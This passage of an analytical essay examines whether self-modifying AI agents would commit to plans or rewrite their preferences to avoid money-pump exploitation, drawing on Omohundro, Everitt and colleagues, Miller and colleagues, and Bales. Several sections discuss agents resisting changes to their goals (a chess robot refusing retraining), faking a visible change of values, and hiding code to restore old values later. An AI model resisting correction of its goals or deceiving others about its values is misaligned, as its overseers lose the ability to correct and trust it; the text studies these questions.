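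They also trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to decide when to plan. It was first trained to imitate 1,024 recorded games that included plans at varying intervals, and then trained with reinforcement learning. It learned faster than a version trained without plans and reached harder goals more consistently. After reinforcement learning, but not after imitation alone, people could also steer it by writing its plans. With their help, it finished the game by collecting diamonds.

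*PilotRL* (2025) reports the opposite result on how often to update a plan. In BabyAI, a set of simple tasks in a grid world, a trained Llama-3.1-8B agent that updated its plan every five steps had a success rate 14.96% lower than one that updated at every step. It also took longer, averaging 24.5 steps, compared with 18.2 for an agent that updated every two steps. The agent was designed to update at every step, so the comparison may favour that method. The two results are compatible if stale plans do more harm in some tasks and unstable plans do more harm in others.

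The timing of a new plan may matter more than the number of plans. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tested an agent that works with a partner and interrupts its current activity only when the partner's behaviour contradicts what it believed. In one setting, the results were:

| What triggers a new plan | New plans per episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|
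| The partner contradicts the agent's beliefs | 2 | 1,533 |
| Ten steps have passed | 43 | 1,490 |
| The partner completes a skill or holds a relevant item | 169 | 1,510 |
| A separate language model decides | 119 | 1,480 |

The rewards are similar, so nearly all the extra planning achieved nothing. Avoiding unnecessary replanning would help an agent with r(p) = p² much more, because the reversal could return each time the agent replanned from the present. A trigger that responds only to unexpected events would not react to the passing of time. It might still react to the $1 offer, which is unexpected but gives the agent no reason to change its plan.

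When a plan breaks, no single way of changing it seems to be best. Tewari describes a 2026 benchmark by Yuan and colleagues in which travel-planning agents lost flights and other bookings. Making a new plan, repairing part of the plan's hierarchy and editing single items each did best under some conditions. New plans changed six to nine itinerary items, while repairs changed one or two.

Other tests come closer to unforeseen trees. In *AdaPlanBench* (2026), a language model plans a household task from general knowledge and learns about a constraint, such as the absence of a tool it was counting on, only when it becomes relevant. The test measures whether the model can revise a plan that seemed reasonable. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (2026) points out that this and similar benchmarks score whether an agent eventually adapts, but not whether it keeps the parts of its earlier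 work that are still valid.

Those are the parts at risk for the cautious agent. A program that took the $250 and a program that answered the $1 offer by swapping B for A would both have responded to a surprise, but only the first would have acted as it would have wanted before the toss. To tell them apart, a test would have to include worthless offers as well as good ones, and count how often the program gives up B when nothing relevant has changed.

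## When would an agent commit, and when would it rewrite its preferences?

A program that can edit its own code may be able to choose between storing a plan that makes it keep B and changing the ranking that makes it want to swap. According to an influential argument from the late 2000s, it would change the ranking.

### Omohundro's two claims

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improving AI systems would become expected-utility maximisers whatever their original design. His argument is based on "vulnerabilities", which use up a system's resources with no benefit from its own point of view. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will waste time and fuel driving in circles. Omohundro also describes a bird that spent a month attacking its reflection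 in a car bumper. Evolution acts only on situations that occur, so it would remove this habit only where shiny bumpers were common. A self-improving system can look for vulnerabilities in situations it has never met, and it has an incentive to remove any it finds. According to Omohundro, a system with no vulnerabilities left must maximise expected utility.

Omohundro's second claim is that such systems will protect their goals, because the best way to maximise your utility is to maximise that utility and not some other one (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009). In an example from Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot resists being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. There are exceptions, such as a very poor system that might accept payment for adopting a marketer's goals.

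The agent with r(p) = p² could remove its vulnerability to the money pump by replacing p² with p, but it would also lose the caution that is part of how it ranks lotteries. Omohundro counts a system as exploited only if it loses resources with no compensating benefit "according to its own values". By this agent's values, the $10 fee is a loss to avoid, but taking A when only A and B are offered is not a mistake. Committing to a plan removes the vulnerability without changing the ranking. Omohundro's first argument therefore gives the agent a reason to do something about the money pump, and his second gives it a reason to prefer commitment to rewriting its preferences.

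The second argument assumes that an agent judges a proposed change by its present standards. Southan, Ward and Semler deny in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal becomes less likely to achieve it, but no longer has that goal, so the agent never fails to pursue a goal it has. If this is right, an agent that rewrote its ranking would not necessarily be irrational. But the argument gives the agent no reason to rewrite its ranking, and predicting what the agent will do still requires knowing how it evaluates the change beforehand.

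### Changing the policy or changing the goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models this evaluation formally. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action together with either the policy or the utility function it will use next. A policy modification changes only what the agent will do, while a utility modification changes what it values and therefore how it behaves. Storing "keep B" is a policy modification. Replacing p² with p is closer to a utility modification, although strictly it changes how the agent weights probabilities, not its utilities.

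They compare three ways of evaluating the future:

| Agent | Whose utility function judges the future? | Whose policy does it expect to follow? | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its later self's | Either | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present one | Its later self's | Avoids harmful changes |

In one example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that lets it change its utility function so that every outcome has maximum utility. A hedonistic agent uses the bug. An ignorant agent is indifferent, because it assumes that it would keep playing as before. A realistic agent predicts that it would stop trying to win, which is bad by its current utility function, so it doesn't use the bug.

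Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, any policy it later adopts will also be optimal by the original utility function. Hibbard had shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that a similar agent will not modify itself, but he assumed that an agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. The newer theorem allows the agent to break ties in any way. An agent will therefore keep its goals if it anticipates the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present goals.

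The same three evaluations give different results for the agent with r(p) = p². A hedonistic version would count replacing p² with p as a gain, because it would then value the coin flip for $100 at $50 instead of $25, although the flip had not changed. An ignorant version, like the naive chooser, assumes that it will keep B after heads, so it sees nothing to fix. A realistic version, like the sophisticated chooser, does have a reason to modify itself. The theorem does not rule this out, because it covers agents that maximise expected utility, whose later selves agree with the original plan.

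Either modification would get the realistic agent the plan worth $168.75. But replacing p² with p gives up more than storing "keep B", because it affects every later choice instead of just one. The agent could also commit by adopting a different ranking until the exploiter leaves and then restoring the old one. Everitt and colleagues note that any policy maximises some utility function, such as one that rewards the agent only for following that policy.

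A designer may want to know whether a goal gives an agent a reason to change that goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes testing this by capping the value the agent expects after a change of goal at the value it would expect if the goal stayed the same, then checking whether its best actions change. To apply a version of this test to the running example, suppose that rewriting is free and the agent cannot commit. It expects $168.75 if it rewrites and $158.75 if it keeps its ranking and pays the fee. The cap removes the $10 advantage of rewriting, so the agent had a reason to rewrite. If the agent can commit for free, it expects $168.75 either way and the cap changes nothing. A designer who wants a program to leave its attitude to risk alone therefore has a reason to make commitment cheap.

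### When rewriting is the commitment

The theorem of Everitt and colleagues also assumes that the environment does not react when the agent modifies itself. Omohundro mentions a case, which he credits to Carl Shulman, where the environment does react. An agent in a conflict might add a desire for revenge to its utility function, even though taking revenge would set back its other goals, and then reveal the change to deter an attack.

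Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop this idea in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*. In one of their examples, Alice can be nice or mean to an AI. The AI would promise her a reward for being nice, but once she has been nice, it gains nothing by giving her the reward. She therefore doesn't believe the promise and is mean. If the AI visibly changes its utility function so that it strongly prefers to keep its promises, she believes it and is nice. The AI then does better by its old utility function than if it had kept that function.

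They give three conditions that probably cover most such cases. The agent must expect to do better by its old utility function, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its utility function at least in part. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would not meet the second condition.

Miller and colleagues argue that changing its utility function can be part of an agent's best behaviour, as judged by the old function. For example, a villain with a scanner that reads utility functions may threaten to shoot the agent unless the agent changes its function. Their argument addresses why the first condition seems paradoxical, which is that the agent could apparently adopt any behaviour that is better by the old function and still keep that function.

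This answer works for the villain, who demands a change of values, but it is less convincing for Alice, who only needs to know that the AI will pay. If she can read the AI's code, an instruction to pay that the AI cannot delete should satisfy her just as well. The exploiter in the running example likewise only cares whether the agent will swap after heads, so a visible instruction to keep B makes the threat of a swap useless. Rewriting has an advantage if others can check an agent's values more easily than its plans, or if a promise has to cover situations that nobody has listed, since a utility function can still rank the options there.

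Rewriting its preferences to gain trust also has drawbacks for an agent. Judged by its old utility function, the agent would do even better if it could fake the change, so others will demand evidence that is hard to fake. The agent might even hide a program that later restores its old values. After the rewrite, it would not want those values back, so it would have to use resources to search for any such program.

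A series of rewrites can also end badly even if the agent approves of each one. In an example from Miller and colleagues, an AI that wants only paperclips allies with one that wants only thumbtacks, and both agree to value the two equally. A powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree because they expect enough extra thumbtacks to make up for the lost paperclips, and the first AI ends up wanting to eliminate paperclips.

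The agent could have prevented this by giving itself, in the first rewrite, a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original goal. That would add a commitment to the rewrite, which might have a drawback, since allies have less reason to trust the agent's new values if the old ones still control which later changes it can make.

### Bales on the costs and benefits

The philosopher Adam Bales argued in 2023 that even highly capable AI systems may not find it worthwhile to remove every vulnerability. He also objects to the theorem itself, because no one has found a money pump for continuity, one of its axioms. An agent that would pay a penny to avoid even a tiny chance of some disaster, no matter how tiny, violates continuity, but the penny reduces its risk, so it suffers no sure loss. Avoiding sure losses therefore doesn't quite make an agent an expected-utility maximiser.

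His main objection is that the agent might gain little. A vulnerability that nobody exploits does no harm, and an exploiter must know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to make the necessary offers. If the vulnerability involves a rare mineral, for instance, the exploiter needs access to that mineral. Events can also lead an agent to a loss without any exploiter, but this gives it a reason to fix only the vulnerabilities that are likely to come up. An exploiter who finds no vulnerability in the agent's preferences can still lie to it, threaten it or trade on better information about the stock market. Bales accepts that access to an AI's source code might make some kinds of exploitation more likely.

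He points out that company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If one member ranks X above Y above Z, another ranks Y above Z above X, and a third ranks Z above X above Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards keep this rule despite strong competition, presumably because exploitation is rare or because voting has other advantages. The comparison is only suggestive, since a board's preferences are usually harder to read than a program's code.

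Satisfying the axioms also takes effort that an agent could put into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets better. The computation may be too much for an agent that describes the world in fine detail. On this point, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a 2022 result by Camara, who showed that for a large class of utility functions, no tractable method produces choices that both satisfy the axioms and maximise the function. The agent must then either maximise its original function only approximately, or satisfy the axioms and give up even that. Bales accepts that approximate maximisation may be feasible, so he treats computation as a real drawback but not a decisive one.

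A successor with changed preferences may pay for things the original does not want, which is the drawback most directly relevant to rewriting. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to exchange C for A, even though the original prefers C. Bales assumes here that the original cares what happens regardless of who chooses.

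The agent with r(p) = p² has the same problem in a milder form. After replacing p² with p, it values B at $150 and A at $100, so it would pay nearly $50 to exchange A for B. By its old ranking, B is worth only $75, so the exchange and the payment would take it from $100 to about $25. The successor would not consider this exploitation, but the original agent would see a trader charging nearly $50 for an exchange that already made it $25 worse off.

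Bales concludes that the disadvantages of complete immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh the benefits. He accepts the weaker claim that AI systems will come closer to maximising expected utility in the situations they meet most often, and especially where exploitation is a serious risk. Commitment achieves something similar, because the agent conforms to expected utility theory in the decision trees where its ranking would lead to a sure loss and stays cautious elsewhere.

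Bales also doubts that we should expect AI systems to modify themselves. Early versions of the argument relied on the fact that a program can edit itself more easily than a person can. Bales instead considers pressure from developers, from selection among competing systems, and from AI that helps to train its successors. *Math for AI safety* (2026) likewise points to selection and to reinforcement learning, which scores an agent's actions with an explicit numerical reward. It also calls the assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback of the classical picture.

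The comparison below predicts which remedy an agent would choose for itself, or which one a designer who shared its attitude to risk would choose for it. It does not cover training, which would penalise the losses that actually occurred instead of letting the agent choose a remedy using its current preferences. Training could produce either changed preferences or a habit of following plans.

### The break-even rate

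Suppose the agent with r(p) = p² expects to face the running example m times and to choose between A and B alone n times. It treats each problem separately and adds up its losses relative to the best it could do by its present ranking. The exploiter charges a $10 fee, and commitment costs k dollars per tree.

| Response | Loss when A and B are offered alone | Loss in each tree |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | $0 | k |
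| Rewrite to r(p) = p | $25 | $0 |
| Rewrite to a cautious utility function | $0 | $18.75 |
| Do neither and pay the fee | $0 | $10 |

An agent that replaces p² with p maximises its average winnings. It refuses the fee and keeps B, which is also the best plan by its old ranking. But it takes B when A and B are offered alone, which costs it $25 each time.

It could instead adopt a concave utility function that makes it choose A over B, so that its caution satisfies independence. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends training AI systems to have this kind of caution, so that they would choose $40 for sure over an even chance of $100, and notes that it is compatible with maximising expected utility. But an agent that satisfies independence and prefers A to B must also swap B for A after heads. It pays the exploiter nothing, but it follows a plan worth only $150 by its original ranking. Paying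 the fee would have left it with $158.75, so by that ranking the rewrite is worse than being exploited.

Commitment therefore competes mainly with the switch to r(p) = p. It costs less if km is below 25n, which means that

m/n < 25/k.

If commitment costs $1 per tree, rewriting is better only if the agent faces more than 25 trees for every isolated choice between A and B. If a single $95 payment covers commitment in every tree, rewriting costs more than committing once the agent faces four isolated choices.

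Surprises make commitment more expensive because they may lead the program to replan and swap after the coin lands heads. If this happens 10% of the time and commitment costs $1, the agent loses $4.56 per decision tree, measured by the value of its plan before the toss. An agent that has rewritten its preferences doesn't have this loss.

Costly planning has a similar effect, since k includes the cost of finding the plan. The running example has only three plans to compare, but in a large tree the search may cost more than the best plan is worth to the agent, in which case the agent does better not to search.

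| Situation | Loss per tree | Trees per isolated choice above which rewriting is better |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment costs $1 and is reliable | $1 | 25 |
| Commitment costs $1 and lapses 10% of the time | $4.56 | 5.5 |
| The agent pays the $10 fee | $10 | 2.5 |
| The agent neither commits nor pays | $18.75 | 1.3 |

Even an agent that can never commit should therefore keep its ranking unless trees like the running example outnumber isolated choices by about four to three. These rates depend on the stakes. If the isolated choices involved a tenth of the money, rewriting would cost $2.50 each time and every number in the last column would be a tenth as large.

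### Rewriting looks cheaper from a distance

An agent that decides whether to rewrite is choosing how it will act in many later situations, so it may not treat them separately. If it plans many small gambles together, its caution largely cancels out. Suppose that it will choose between A and B three times, and only the total matters:

| Response | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Commit to the best joint plan | $310.94 − k |
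| Rewrite to r(p) = p and take B each time | $309.38 |
| Do neither and take A each time | $300 |

If the agent treated the three choices separately, rewriting its preferences would cost it $75. When it judges the choices together, rewriting is only $1.56 worse than the best plan, so the agent should rewrite if committing to that plan would cost more than $1.56. If it cannot commit at all, giving up caution is the best option by its own cautious ranking.

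One large choice can reverse this. Suppose the agent expects a hundred of the ordinary choices and one choice between a sure $100,000 and a 50% chance of $300,000. If it changes nothing, it takes the sure money every time and gets $110,000. If it switches to r(p) = p, it gambles every time, which is worth only about $89,600 by its present ranking.

The agent could avoid this by rewriting its preferences to fit a concave utility function that is almost straight over a few hundred dollars but bends noticeably over a few hundred thousand. It would then take B in the ordinary choices and the sure $100,000 in the large one. Its old ranking values these choices together at about $114,150. The case for rewriting is strongest here, because the agent satisfies independence and loses little that its old ranking valued. But it has to know roughly what stakes it will face, and its new preferences will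 remain if those stakes change.

### Living with small losses

An agent may also decide to leave itself as it is. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, point out that people are exploitable in theory but don't repeatedly lose money this way. They fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks, but they generally notice blatant exploitation. An AI that could limit its losses in the same way would have little reason to change. An expected-utility maximiser would find small avoidable losses intolerable, but an agent that is not yet one might accept them.

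They also see a danger in rewriting. An expected-utility maximiser will give up anything its utility function omits for the smallest gain in what it includes. An agent that does not fully understand its own values might leave out something it cares about when it rewrites its preferences and lose it for good, and the damage could grow as its later self became more capable. This is less of a worry for an agent that wants only money and knows the exact formula for its preferences than for a system that learned its values in training and has no complete description of them. Such a system might reasonably pay a few $10 fees to avoid a permanent mistake.

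However, the agent partly controls the number of fees. If exploiters learn that it pays $10, they have a reason to return, so m may rise. Armstrong and colleagues accept that the case for becoming rational is strongest in a competitive environment, where others are likely to exploit theoretical weaknesses. They add that agents might also agree to give up some individual rationality for group cohesion. Without such an agreement, an agent can start by accepting small losses, keep count of them, and buy a commitment device if the fees add up, without changing its ranking.
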